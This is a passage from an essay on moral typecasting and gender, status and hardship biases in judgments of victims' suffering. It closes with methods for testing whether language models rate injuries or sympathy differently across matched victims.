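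The pain result is the largest of these and seems to support the claim that people think men suffer less, but the questions asked what society generally believes, and someone can report a stereotype without sharing it. Tolerating pain is also different from feeling less of it, as with the ice-water task in the 2009 paper. Emotional reactions showed no gap, which suggests that the extra protection for women comes more from a social norm than from stronger feeling. This reading is tentative, since people aren't always good at reporting how strongly they would react to something they have only read about.

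Participants also completed a questionnaire about how much money they would want for breaking moral rules against harming others. Those who were more averse to causing harm paid more to spare the woman, but not to spare the man. In this experiment, at least, people who were more concerned about harm showed a larger gender gap.

### Rival explanations of the gender gap

Graso and Reynolds offer four explanations for why harm to women seems worse, including stereotyped typecasting. They allow that several may apply at once.

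The evolutionary explanation is that groups whose customs protected women may have grown faster, because a group of twenty women and four men can have far more children than a group of four women and twenty men. If so, the preference for protecting women should fade as the people being judged get older. Graso and Reynolds cite two results that fit this prediction. People's tendency to save a woman's life over a man's disappeared when the two were past middle age, and so did the extra pity people felt on seeing photographs of women in pain. But an explanation based on agency predicts roughly the same thing, because old men look less strong and less threatening than young men. Babies would make a better test, because neither a baby boy nor a baby girl is much of an agent, but the girl has the same future capacity to bear children as any other girl.

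Base rates are a simpler explanation. Men commit most physical violence and, according to the review, have 61% more muscle than women, so a man's attack on a woman is likely to do more damage than an attack on another man. Women also report more stress and worse health. A rater who used these facts to estimate an injury would rate women's harm higher without being biased in the ordinary sense. But base rates do not explain everything. Most physical violence is between men, so someone who relied on that fact alone would picture the victim of an unspecified assault as male.

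The last explanation is cultural change, particularly growing support for gender equality. If it is right, the gap should differ between countries and generations. Few experiments have examined this, because most participants live in Western countries.

Graso and other colleagues also studied harm that comes as a side effect of something useful. People were less willing to endorse a weight-loss drug if its side effects fell on women than on men, and the same was true of a programme that would help many people but offend some. PsyPost's *New psychology research shows people are more willing to harm men than women* describes one of the experiments, in which researchers asked 225 people about areas where society has traditionally expected women to make sacrifices, such as parenthood. Graso and Reynolds report that the bias persisted there. One of the researchers suggested to PsyPost that feminists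 and egalitarians may accept harm to men because they think men have benefited throughout history. If so, the preference is about fairness between groups, and a person could hold it while believing that the drug's side effects feel the same to everyone.

The pattern is not universal, especially for perpetrators. Zedlacher and Yanagida (2023), in *Gender biases in attributions of blame for workplace mistreatment*, showed 880 Austrian workers videos in which one employee angrily insults a colleague or leaves the colleague out of lunch. They filmed 32 versions with eight professional actors so that the results for each gender would not depend on one actor. Viewers felt more moral anger toward female perpetrators than male ones and attributed more intent to them, particularly when a woman excluded another woman. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people expect women to be warm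 and judge them harshly when they are not. The finding is hard to reconcile with a general rule that people cast men as perpetrators.

Their study measured blame rather than pain, so men may still seem to suffer less. But this is supposed to happen because people see men as agents of harm and therefore not as patients, and viewers in this study saw more intent in the women. *Gender and Deception*, a set of experiments on fraud and other dishonesty, varied, among other things, whether the person deceived was called Ashley or Josh. It found only preliminary support for the idea that deceiving women seems worse. The size of the gender effect evidently depends a good deal on the kind of harm.

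### Assumptions of vulnerability

Most research on powerful people is about whether others think they are likely to be harmed, rather than how much others think they suffer. Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026), in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, use the term "assumptions of vulnerability" for beliefs about which people or things are especially open to harm and mistreatment. They report twelve studies with more than 6,000 participants in total. An earlier version with eight studies, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues' *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, gives many of the details.

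The measure consists of three statements, that a target is especially vulnerable to being harmed, to mistreatment and to victimization. Respondents rate each from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (completely vulnerable). The statements include the word "especially" because when respondents in earlier studies rated whether ordinary adults can feel pain or fear, their answers bunched at the top of the scale. Almost nobody thinks that a chief executive cannot feel pain, so the premise that people deny suffering to the powerful is false if taken literally.

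In a pilot study, 139 Americans rated six targets. A child with Down's syndrome scored 4.15, an orphan girl 4.13, a newborn puppy 3.80, a professional wrestler 2.42, a certified accountant 2.06 and the chief executive of a Fortune 500 company 1.85. Gray and Wegner's Study 4b did not compare a chief executive with somebody in an ordinary office job. In the pilot, that difference was small, with the accountant only about a quarter of a standard deviation above the executive. Most of the gap between the executive and the orphan reflects a difference between adults and children.

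Respondents rated wrestlers as more vulnerable than accountants, presumably because wrestlers get hurt at work, even though wrestlers are among the toughest people most respondents can think of. Assumptions of vulnerability therefore seem to depend heavily on exposure to harm, and they are a poor guide to how much pain respondents think a given injury would cause.

The main studies grouped the targets into four clusters: the Othered (undocumented immigrants, Muslims and transgender people), the Powerful (people in authority, state troopers and corporate leaders), the Environment and the Divine. Liberals rated the Othered as more vulnerable than conservatives did, and conservatives rated the Powerful as more vulnerable than liberals did.

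The published averages and correlations make it possible to estimate how the gap between the two clusters changes with politics. Let z be a respondent's conservatism in standard deviations from the average, r the correlation of each cluster's rating with conservatism, and s the standard deviation of that rating. Then

gap(z) = average gap + z × (r_Othered × s_Othered − r_Powerful × s_Powerful)

| Sample | Othered | Powerful | Average gap | Gap for more liberal respondents (z = −1) | Gap for more conservative respondents (z = 1) |
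|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 932 online participants | 3.87 | 2.45 | 1.42 | 2.14 | 0.70 |
| 1,832 religious Americans | 3.64 | 2.72 | 0.92 | 1.44 | 0.40 |

Most conservatives see a smaller gap in vulnerability between these groups than liberals do, but they still see one. *Management study finds political battles stem from opposing views* (Manne, 2026) overstates this by saying that conservatives see all the groups as equally vulnerable. In *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (Dolan, 2026), Womick says that even people on the far right ranked immigrants and transgender people as more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives. Liberals and conservatives also disagree more about the marginalised than about the powerful. In the religious sample, conservatism correlated at −.41 with the perceived vulnerability of the Othered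 and at .15 with that of the Powerful, so politics explained about 2% of the differences in how vulnerable people thought the powerful were.

Whether immigrants are more open to mistreatment than state troopers is partly a factual question, and a respondent who says yes may have good evidence, so not all of these assumptions should be treated as bias. Womick and colleagues describe them as beliefs about how the world is, which feed into moral judgments but are not moral judgments themselves. They also write that powerful people seem better suited to the role of agent than to that of patient. This is a looser position than the one Gray, a co-author, took with Wegner in 2009.

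The team also tried to change people's assumptions in an experiment with 506 participants. They read about the head of an investment bank who hurries past a homeless man after he asks her for money at the entrance to a garage at dusk. Some participants first wrote a few sentences about how the executive could be vulnerable, some wrote about how the homeless man could be, and the rest wrote nothing. Writing about the executive's vulnerability raised the rating for chief executives to 2.71, compared with 2.40 among those who wrote nothing. It also made her refusal seem less wrong, at 3.85 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.34.

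This fits the half of typecasting that concerns blame, since readers who had thought of the executive as a possible victim held her less to account. But the story suggests a simpler explanation. Thinking about how a woman walking alone to her car at nightfall could be harmed also gives readers a good reason for her to hurry. When people wrote about the homeless man's vulnerability instead, their condemnation of the executive was 4.38, practically the same as among people who wrote nothing. The story also mixes rank with gender, because the executive is a woman and the beggar is a man. Matched pairs for a language model would have to separate the two.

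### Sympathy for executives and companies

Empathy ratings have produced clearer evidence about high-ranking victims. In *(Anti-)Egalitarianism Differentially Predicts Empathy for Members of Advantaged Versus Disadvantaged Groups*, Lucas and Kteily (2018) asked whether people who favour social hierarchy are less empathetic in general. They used examples of harmful events, actions or policies whose victims were either advantaged, such as corporate executives and state officials, or disadvantaged, such as blue-collar workers and schoolteachers.

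Egalitarians felt more empathy than supporters of hierarchy when the victim was disadvantaged, and less when the victim was advantaged. Supporters of hierarchy reported moderate empathy for both, while egalitarians reported much more for disadvantaged victims than for advantaged ones (Kellogg Insight, 2018). The pattern resembles the one for assumptions of vulnerability, where one side distinguishes sharply between groups and the other does so slightly or not at all.

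People sometimes give powerful victims less sympathy, but this depends heavily on who is judging. If seeing someone as an agent automatically made people see them less as a patient, we would expect people of every political outlook to show the effect, because an executive has the same power whoever is judging. Attitudes to inequality explain the variation more easily. An egalitarian may believe that a sacked executive feels dreadful and still reserve their concern for people with fewer resources. A rater may also take the executive's savings into account, without holding anything against executives, because money softens some losses.

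*Preference for hierarchy is associated with reduced empathy* supports the older view that people who favor hierarchy have less empathy in general, and also links this preference to more counter-empathy (pleasure at another person's misfortune). The disagreement may come from the choice of victims. A study of mainly disadvantaged or foreign victims will find egalitarians more empathetic overall, and adding enough executives will shrink the difference. Kay, Ponce de Leon and colleagues (2023), in *Motivated Egalitarianism*, argue that researchers have too often treated egalitarianism as only the absence of a bias, when it also influences how people perceive others.

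Companies are an extreme case of agency without feeling. Rai and Diermeier, in *Corporations Are Cyborgs* (2015), found that companies draw anger when they do wrong but little sympathy when they are wronged. They suggest this is because people think a company can plan and intend but cannot feel. Typecasting predicts this pattern, but people may also be right, because a company has no nervous system. If it loses money to fraud, any suffering is that of its employees, owners and customers, so a low severity rating for the firm itself is not a sign of bias.

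Politics makes some difference even here. In one of the early studies by Womick and colleagues, conservatives rated corporations as more vulnerable than liberals did. *Anti-Egalitarians Are Lenient Toward Corporate Misconduct* (2025) reports a similar difference in how people judge companies as wrongdoers, but only mixed evidence that seeing companies as having minds explains it. Given that mixed evidence, Rai and Diermeier's explanation may not extend from companies to the people who run them, especially since nobody doubts that executives have feelings.

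### The belief that hardship toughens people

Cheek and Shafir, in *The Thick Skin Bias in Judgments about People in Poverty* (2020), found that people judged the same bad event to be less harmful to a poor person than to a better-off one. If power made people seem insensitive to pain, we would expect the opposite, because the poor would seem especially sensitive. The underlying belief is that hardship toughens people, so someone who has been through a lot will hardly notice another misfortune.

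The belief has some basis, since people do get used to some things, but poverty also makes many misfortunes worse. A broken washing machine may cost a cleaner a week's food money, while a lawyer would find it a nuisance. A rater who considered these consequences would usually rate the cleaner's suffering higher.

Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz reported a related pattern for physical pain in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (2012). White and Black Americans both assumed that Black people feel less pain than white people, as did registered nurses and nursing students. Nurses' estimates of pain can affect who gets pain relief. Further experiments linked the belief to perceived status and the hardship people associate with low status, rather than to race itself.

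That last finding is a difficulty for the general premise. On the typecasting view of powerful groups, low status should go with greater perceived pain, but in Trawalter and colleagues' experiments it went with less. Graso and Reynolds describe women as the group that people associate less with power and status, yet people think women tolerate less pain. No simple relation between status and perceived pain fits both cases.

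Typecasting could perhaps still explain these findings if people also stereotype the groups as dangerous. Womick and colleagues note that conservative portrayals of undocumented immigrants often feature drug cartel members who shrug off gunfire. These immigrants are shown as low in status but also as dangerous agents, so typecasting would predict that they seem insensitive to pain. The same might apply to Black men, whom racist stereotypes also portray as dangerous. It applies less well to the poor as a whole. Trawalter and colleagues' explanation is that people infer toughness from a hard life, which covers both groups without assuming that anyone sees them as villains.

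There still seems to be a conflict with assumptions of vulnerability. In the experiment with the garage, people rated the homeless at 4.11 out of 5, which hardly suggests that they regard them as tough. The two findings are compatible if one separates how often harm happens from how much each instance hurts. Write p for the number of injuries someone is likely to suffer in a year and s for the suffering from each one. The suffering to expect in a year is then

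p × s

Suppose a rater thinks a homeless man is three times as likely as an accountant to be beaten up, but that each beating hurts him only two-thirds as much. The rater expects him to suffer twice as much over the year and will call him highly vulnerable. But the same rater will rate any particular beating as more severe for the accountant. A vulnerability scale mainly measures the probability of harm (p), and a question about a described injury mainly measures its severity (s), so researchers can't infer one from the other.

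### What a model trained on human text might do

These findings lead to conflicting predictions for a language model trained on human writing and feedback. Some of the predictions can be true together because the findings concern different ratings.

| Pattern the model might copy | Who would get the lower rating | Where people have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Women as victims, moral chivalry | Men | Expected pain from a joke or a dismissal; money paid to prevent shocks |
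| Egalitarian concern | Executives and officials | Empathy |
| Hardship toughens people | Poor people, Black people | Expected pain or harm |
| Coolness toward an out-group | Whichever group the model's human raters favour least | Empathy |

Models will most likely give powerful victims lower empathy ratings. In Lucas and Kteily's research, egalitarians strongly favoured disadvantaged victims, while supporters of hierarchy favoured neither group. Suppose a fraction q of the people who rate a model's answers are egalitarians with an empathy gap of g points in favour of the disadvantaged, and the rest have no gap. The average gap is then q × g, which shrinks as egalitarians become rarer but never changes sign. A model that learned from these ratings would lean toward the disadvantaged even if only a minority of its raters did.

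The sum would be different if the other raters actively disliked the disadvantaged group. People who enjoy an out-group's misfortunes have a negative gap, and enough of them could reverse the average. The result would then depend on which raters a developer hired and which groups they belonged to. Training a model to be more averse to harm could also have uneven effects. In the shock experiment, more harm-averse participants paid more only to spare the woman, and the training might work the same way.

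Severity ratings could easily go in the opposite direction. If a model's training text contains the belief that hardship toughens people, the model may estimate that a homeless man's broken wrist hurts less than a banker's, while expressing more sympathy for the homeless man. A single question about how "serious" the injury was would blend the two tendencies, so a model with both biases might appear neutral.

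A test can separate the effects of rank and hardship by varying both. Suppose four people crush a finger in the same car door: an executive who grew up poor, an executive who grew up comfortably, and two clerks with the same two childhoods. If power lowers perceived pain, both executives should get lower severity ratings than the clerks. If the model has learned to associate hardship with toughness, the two who grew up poor should get the lower ratings, whatever their jobs. Low ratings for both executives could still come from dislike, so the test also needs a counterpart to the charity leader, such as an executive who has given most of her fortune to a children's hospital.

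## How to tell an estimate of harm from the weight given to it

A language model may rate a homeless man's broken wrist and a banker's as equally severe if it estimates that the homeless man feels less pain but gives his pain more weight. A researcher needs to ask other questions to distinguish this model from one that treats the two men alike.

The factual estimate is what a judge believes happened to the victim: the injury, the pain and its duration, and any lasting loss. The affective weight is how much concern the judge gives the same harm, depending on who suffers it. For a model, this weight is only a pattern in the answers and doesn't imply that the model feels anything. Moral typecasting in its strict form is about the factual estimate, while moral chivalry could be entirely about the weight.

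### What goes into a severity rating

A simple formula shows how the two combine:

rating = scale offset + scale factor × weight × estimated harm

The offset and the factor describe how the rater uses the scale. The offset is where the rater starts for almost any injury, which might be 3 for one rater and 1 for another. The factor is how quickly the ratings rise as injuries get worse. Any of the four terms can differ between groups of victims.

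| Term | What a higher value for women than for men would mean |
|---|---|
| Estimated harm | The rater believes the woman was hurt more |
| Weight | The rater treats the same harm as mattering more when a woman suffers it |
| Scale factor | The rater moves up the scale faster for women, so the same harm gets a higher number |
| Scale offset | The rater adds a constant to women's ratings, however slight the injury |

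Researchers can't separate the weight from the scale factor using severity ratings, because only their product affects the number. The offset is easier to isolate. If a researcher describes increasingly serious injuries and plots the ratings, a difference in offset gives two parallel lines, one for women and one for men. A difference in weight or scale factor makes the lines spread apart as the injuries get worse. A belief that men always suffer a fifth less, for example, would also make the lines spread apart, so the researcher can't tell from the graph whether the cause is that belief or a difference in weight.

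*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gives an example of condemnation instead of severity. Researchers pushed the model Qwen3 toward disgust and had it rate moral stories. The model condemned the acts more strongly overall, but it still condemned harmful acts more than harmless ones. This looks like a change in the offset, although the slope could also have changed somewhat while the relation with harm stayed positive.

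Real scales don't follow the formula exactly. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* cites evidence that a 4 on the common 0–10 pain scale might not mean twice as much pain as a 2. If the steps near the top of a scale cover more harm than the steps near the bottom, a constant difference in estimated harm will produce a gap in ratings that shrinks as injuries get worse.

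### A worked example

A driver opens a car door into the path of a cyclist, who falls and hurts a shoulder. The cyclist is a woman in one version and a man in the other. On a scale from 1 to 7, a model rates the severity of the injury in some chats and its sympathy for the cyclist in others. A researcher then adds two facts to both versions, a pain score of 6 out of 10 and a recovery time of five weeks, and asks for both ratings again. All the numbers in the table are invented.

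| Question | Woman | Man | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity, injury loosely described | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Severity, pain and recovery time stated | 4.4 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Sympathy, injury loosely described | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Sympathy, pain and recovery time stated | 5.1 | 4.7 | 0.4 |

The severity gap falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when the story states the pain and recovery time. Most of the original gap therefore came from the model filling in worse facts for the woman. The remaining 0.1 could come from the weight given to the harm, how the model uses the scale, or something the story still doesn't specify, such as how frightened the cyclist was.

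The sympathy gap doesn't change, so different guesses about pain and recovery can't explain it. It looks like a difference in weight, but it could also be an offset, meaning that the model expresses more sympathy for women whatever happens to them. A third version of the story, in which the cyclist swerves and is unhurt, would help to settle this. The weight multiplies the harm, so it has no effect when there is no harm. If the gap is still 0.4 for an unhurt cyclist, the model is expressing more sympathy for women in general, not giving their injuries extra weight.

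Measuring gaps this small takes many answers. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 1 point and the researcher collects 100 for each of the four severity averages, the change in the gap from 0.5 to 0.1 has a standard error of 0.2. The change is then two standard errors, barely enough to tell it from chance. Collecting 400 answers for each average would halve the standard error. The result would still hold only for this story, so a real study needs dozens of different accidents.

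The rating scale in the example stops at 7 to make copying less likely. If the story gives a pain score of 6 out of 10 and the question also asks for a number out of 10, the model may repeat the 6, and the gap would then disappear because of copying.

### Which facts to fix

Typecasting is a theory about how much pain people think is there, so a story that states the pain score removes the guess that typecasting would affect. A better test uses three versions of each story. The first describes the injury loosely. The second gives physical details, such as a cracked collarbone that needs five weeks to heal, but leaves out how much it hurts. The third includes both the physical details and the pain score.

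If the gap between the two victims' ratings shrinks when the story specifies the physical injury, the model had inferred a worse injury for one victim. If the gap shrinks only when the story also specifies the pain, the model had inferred the same injury for both but less pain for one, as typecasting predicts for a moral agent. A gap that remains after both steps suggests that the model gives the victims' suffering different weight or uses the rating scale differently for each.

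Pain scores are also less factual than they look, because they normally come from the patient. In *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs*, Chinese observers believed that typical women are more sensitive to pain than typical men and more willing to report it. A rater with the second belief may assume that a man who scores his pain at 6 is in more pain than a woman who gives the same score, and so rate his injury as worse. Describing behaviour that is harder to exaggerate, such as waking four times a night, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

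In the same study, observers rated pain intensity and the need for medication separately. The gender of the person they were judging affected neither rating, even though the observers held general beliefs about men and women. A stereotype that someone states when asked may have no effect on how they judge a particular person, so asking a model what it thinks of men and women in general might not show how it would rate an individual's pain.

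### Countable questions and real outcomes

Another way to get the factual estimate is to ask for something countable instead of asking how badly the cyclist was hurt. The researcher can ask how many weeks she will need before she can lift a suitcase, or how many people out of 100 in her position would still have nightmares about the crash a year later. The answers could turn out to be right or wrong, and this kind of question leaves less room for expressing concern.

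The question must ask about something that typecasting would affect. The theory predicts that people will think a very virtuous person feels less pain, but not that they will expect the person's broken collarbone to heal faster. Asking how many nights the pain would keep the cyclist awake is therefore a better test than asking when the bone will heal.

If a model predicts a longer recovery for women, the difference may be accurate. Sex, age and income all affect some outcomes, and a model that ignored them would make worse predictions. The researcher therefore has to compare

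error in the gap = predicted gap − real gap

If the model predicts that women with a certain shoulder injury take a week longer than men to recover, and good records show the same difference, there is no bias to explain. If the records show no difference, the model's estimate of the difference is off by a week. But the records have to cover the people the question is about. Hospital data cover only people who sought treatment, so if men tend to stay at home with minor injuries, the data will exaggerate how long injured men take to recover.

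Averages can also hide errors in judging individuals. *Adult judgments of children's pain and fear during venipuncture* compared adults' ratings of children having blood taken with the children's own ratings. The adults matched the child's rating 35% of the time for boys but only 26% for girls. They both overestimated and underestimated girls' pain more often than boys'. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, so a study of average pain alone could miss much of the difference in accuracy. A model test should report the typical size of the errors for each group as well as the average gap.

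### Badly hurt, for a man

Severity questions have another weakness, which psychologists call shifting standards. People often judge a member of a group against what they expect of that group. For example, an article by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology notes that Michelle Obama, at 5 feet 11 inches, is shorter than Barack Obama, at 6 feet 1 inch, but she is very tall for a woman while he is only tall for a man. In research the article describes, people judged women and men equally "tall" but gave higher estimates of the men's height in feet and inches. They also judged some women "more financially successful" than men they thought earned more.

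Biernat and Manis (1994), in *Shifting Standards and Stereotype-Based Judgments*, ran four studies to test their model of stereotype-based judgment. The model implies that subjective ratings may fail to reveal the rater's stereotypes, because they encourage raters to use a different standard for each group. A grant summary on Grantome calls such scales "slippery", since the rater can adjust what each step means. It contrasts them with "common rule" scales such as inches or dollars, whose units stay the same for everyone.

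Raters may judge how "badly hurt" someone is against what they expect for that person's sex. Suppose a rater thinks the woman will suffer for six weeks after the fall from the bicycle and the man for five, but expects a typical fall to cause five weeks of suffering for a woman and three and a half for a man. The woman's injury is then one week worse than expected and the man's is one and a half weeks worse, so the rater may call the man more badly hurt while believing that the woman will suffer longer. If the expectations differed by exactly one week, the two would get equal ratings, and the ratings would not reveal the stereotype.

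In the formula, the offset or the scale factor now depends on the victim's group, so a gap of zero on a severity scale is weak evidence that a rater estimates equal harm. Weeks, Robinson and colleagues (2023) replicated the effect for judgments of socioeconomic status in *Race‐based shifting standards of SES*, where the standard shifted with the person's race. The same problem could therefore affect ratings of rich and poor victims.

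Language models may also shift their standards in this way, since they learn words like "tall" and "badly" from people who do. Researchers can test this directly by asking a model to rate the same matched pair on both kinds of scale. If the model predicts more weeks of pain for the woman but gives both cyclists the same severity rating, it is probably using a different standard for each.

Taste researchers partly remedy this while keeping the rating scale. In *Variation in TAS2R receptor genes explains differential bitterness of two common antibiotics*, participants rated bitterness on a scale whose top was the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind. They practised by rating 15 imagined or remembered sensations, not all of them tastes. A shared top makes participants less likely to use "strong" to mean "strong for a pill". The brain-imaging dataset *Spacetop* uses a similar scale because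 ratings from different studies are often not comparable. For injuries, the top of the scale could be the worst harm any human being could suffer, with a few fixed examples lower down.

### Asking about harm and sympathy in separate chats

A model should rate severity in one chat and sympathy in another, so that neither answer can influence the other. In the follow-up to their study of personal conflicts, Sharma and colleagues used a single prompt to ask for seven ratings in a fixed order, each with a one-sentence justification. Harm came third, after how vulnerable the person seemed and how much protection they needed. A model that has just explained why a woman needs protection may well then rate the harm to her as high.

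The questions came in the same order for men and women, so the order can't create a gender gap by itself. But if a model rates men and women differently only on how much protection they need, that difference can spread to its later answers. Six of the seven ratings, all but vulnerability, could then show a gap that started in only one.

Separate questions are useful only if estimates and feelings can vary independently, and there is some evidence that they do in people. In *The relationship between different facets of empathy, pain perception and compassion fatigue*, about 1,200 physicians rated women's pain as slightly more intense than men's (d = 0.17), an effect that came mainly from female physicians. But the physicians' own distress did not differ clearly by the patient's gender (d = 0.06). This is the reverse of the cyclist example, where the gap in estimates closed but the gap in sympathy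 remained. The difference is small, though, and a doctor's own discomfort is not quite the same as sympathy.

### Rating the stakes, not the blame

One could also tell the model to keep its estimate of harm separate from the weight it gives that harm. The taste researchers did this with people, telling them not to let liking or disliking a sample affect their rating of its intensity. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, where they used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to get severity ratings for 135 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved wrongly. They told the model to "Rate the stakes, not the blame" and not to let any view about fault influence the number.

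The scale ran from 1 to 7, with descriptions for the odd numbers. A 1 covered matters of taste or mild annoyances that people would forget within days. A 3 covered hurt feelings or small sums of money, and a 5 covered lasting damage such as a broken friendship or sustained distress. A 7 covered life-altering matters, including physical safety, health, a child's welfare and financial ruin. The team ran the prompt three times for each post and averaged the results.

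All three runs gave the same rating to 98 of the 135 posts, and their ratings differed by one point on the rest. Human annotators also picked the more serious post in each of 68 pairs. The model's F1 score against their majority choice was 0.85, where 1 is perfect, and individual annotators averaged 0.88. The annotators' average is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority.

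This makes the prompt a good starting point, but consistent ratings can still be biased. A model that added half a point whenever the victim was a woman would do so in all three runs, and its ratings could still match people's if they added the same half point. Chen and colleagues studied how readers change their minds about moral conflicts and had no reason to use matched pairs, so their ratings don't show whether the instruction reduces a gender gap.

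The instruction may well leave most of the gap in place. Schein and Gray argue that ratings of harm partly reflect what the rater thinks of the perpetrator. The instruction addresses that directly, but it doesn't rule out considering who the victim is. The scale also includes how much is at stake "materially or emotionally", which leaves room for extra concern about one person's distress. It covers the whole situation instead of one person's injury, and its highest level mentions children, so a child's involvement may raise the rating for reasons that have little to do with how badly anyone was hurt.

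In a version for matched pairs, the researcher would tell the model to rate only what happened to the injured person and to give the same injury the same rating, whoever suffers it. The second instruction might mask a difference in the model's estimates, so the researcher should run the pairs with and without it.

In an earlier prompt, Chen and colleagues asked about several features at once, including severity, reversibility and the type of harm. They dropped it partly because the answers largely rose and fell together. This may have happened because serious conflicts are harder to reverse, or because the model formed a single impression and used it for every answer.

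### Making the model choose

Forced choices avoid the rating scale altogether. A researcher might write that an ambulance can reach only one of two injured people first and ask where it should go. If the model weighs each person's harm and picks the larger product, it sends the ambulance to the woman when

her weight × her estimated harm > his weight × his estimated harm

The offset and scale factor no longer affect the result. The researcher can make the man's injury gradually worse until the model chooses each person half the time. Suppose this happens when the woman faces 40 minutes of severe pain and the man faces 50. If harm is proportional to minutes, and the model treats the pain as feeling the same to both, it gives her harm 50/40 = 1.25 times the weight of his.

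Choices can also measure a model's factual estimate of harm, if the model is asked who is in more pain rather than whom to help. *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language* (2024) used an efficient form of this method with human annotators, who saw four sentences at a time and picked the most and least stereotypical. Those two picks settle five of the six pairwise comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. A model could pick the most and least hurt of four accident victims in the same way.

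However, comparing a man and a woman directly can lead the model to apply a rule such as "women and children first", as may have happened in the footbridge experiment. A less obvious approach is to compare each cyclist's injury with the same set of other injuries, such as a sprained ankle and a broken leg, described without mentioning gender, so that the model never has to choose openly between a man and a woman.

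Models' choices can also depend on how the options are labelled. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated a study in which models chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the preferences. The original study had also spread the characters unevenly between the two labels, so a model that favoured one label could seem to favour one kind of person. When Oh and Demberg balanced the options, some models chose at random on several dimensions.

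Those tests used older models, and newer ones may be more consistent, but it takes little effort to present each pair in both orders and with more than one set of labels. A model that picks the first option 60% of the time, regardless of who it is, will then choose the woman 60% of the time in one order and 40% in the other, which averages to no preference.

### Which judgment came first

When a study has ratings of both harm and sympathy, researchers often use mediation analysis to test whether one explains the other. For example, a model might express more sympathy for women only because it estimates more harm to them, and not because it has special concern for women as such. To test this, researchers calculate how strongly the victim's gender predicts estimated harm, and how strongly estimated harm predicts sympathy among victims of the same gender. They multiply the two to get the indirect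 effect, which is supposed to be the part of gender's effect on sympathy that passes through estimated harm.

The calculation assumes the order of events and can't test it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being a woman correlates at 0.2 with estimated harm and at 0.2 with sympathy, and that harm and sympathy correlate at 0.6. The indirect effect through harm is

0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.117

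Estimated harm therefore appears to account for about 58% of gender's effect on sympathy, but the calculation uses the same numbers and gives the same answer if sympathy is treated as the cause of estimated harm. The data fit both explanations equally well. They also fit a third, in which the model treats the woman as more innocent and this raises both ratings.

*What mediation analysis can (not) do* uses simulated data to demonstrate the problem. The simulations generated the supposed mediator in several ways, including as a real cause of the outcome and as something merely correlated with it. Significant results didn't show which way had been used. *Unwarranted inferences from statistical mediation tests* (Fiedler and Harris, 2018) analyzed articles published in 2015 and found that researchers commonly concluded from a single significant test that they had found the true mediator.

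Matched pairs assign the victim's gender at random, so they show that gender affects each rating, but not how the ratings affect each other. Sharma and colleagues found that several ratings changed along with the models' verdicts, but they rightly caution that this does not yet establish a causal influence.

The order of a model's answers also doesn't help distinguish its estimate of harm from the weight it gives that harm. Answers from separate chats have no order, and in a shared chat the first number can influence the second, but only because the researcher asked for it first.

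Testing which judgment influences the other requires changing each one separately. Adding a week to the stated recovery time should raise sympathy if estimated harm drives it. Telling the model that the cyclist had just stopped to help a lost child makes her more likeable without changing the fall. If the estimated pain then rises, sympathy is influencing the estimate. Typecasting predicts a lower estimate, since the cyclist now looks like a moral agent, so either result would be informative. Mentioning that it was her birthday would be a more neutral way to raise sympathy.

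### Wording, users and missing answers

Small changes in a question's wording can have large effects, such as the switch from "responsible" to "at fault" in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*. Averaging over several phrasings partly protects against this. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), a study of attitudes to a Dutch street language, used eight versions of the instructions and ran each prompt five times.

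A model can also react too little to wording. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that rewording moral scenarios moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, a GPT-4 model's by 0.42 and Llama 3.1's by 1.18. If a model's ratings hardly move when the meaning changes, we can learn little from equal ratings for two victims. Each set of prompts should therefore include a change that ought to move the ratings, such as a broken collarbone instead of a bruised one, to check that it does.

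The user's profession can also affect a model's rating. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* reports 12,000 conversations in which the user revealed a profession, such as judge or debt collector, through four neutral messages about work, then asked how wrong an act was from 0 to 100. The average rating for breaking the law differed between professions by up to 36 points in GPT-4.1 mini and up to 22 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

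The two models were small and were asked about wrongness, not injury, but an effect that large could easily hide a half-point gap on a seven-point scale. The researchers also could not find a neutral baseline, because in pilot runs even a generic introduction led the models to assign the user a profession. A severity study should therefore use the same user description for both halves of each pair, and repeat the pairs with several descriptions in case the gap depends on who is asking.

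Refusals and evasive answers were rare in that study, at 102 of the 12,000 conversations, but they clustered on the more debatable acts. Evasive answers that still contained a usable number tended to give lower ratings than straightforward ones, so excluding them would have raised the averages. In a matched-pair study, excluding such answers could create a gap between genders if the model hedges more about one of them. Calculating the range of possible averages shows how large the error could be. If 16 of 50 answers are missing and the other 34 average 3 on a seven-point scale, the full average could be from 2.4 (if every missing answer were a 1) to 4.3 (if every one were a 7).

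The gap in the cyclist example could also vanish because the ratings reach the top of the scale. If the added facts make the injury so severe that both versions get a 7, the ratings will match even if the model still gives the woman's harm more weight. The facts should therefore describe an injury moderate enough to keep the average rating near the middle of the scale.

### A clean test

A test of typecasting has to vary the victim's moral agency, general agency and group independently. Each accident could happen to a man or a woman. The victim could have an outstanding record of good deeds, a record of cruelty or no particular moral record, and could be a chief executive or a bookkeeper. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions of each story, with the victim's age, build and injury the same in all of them.

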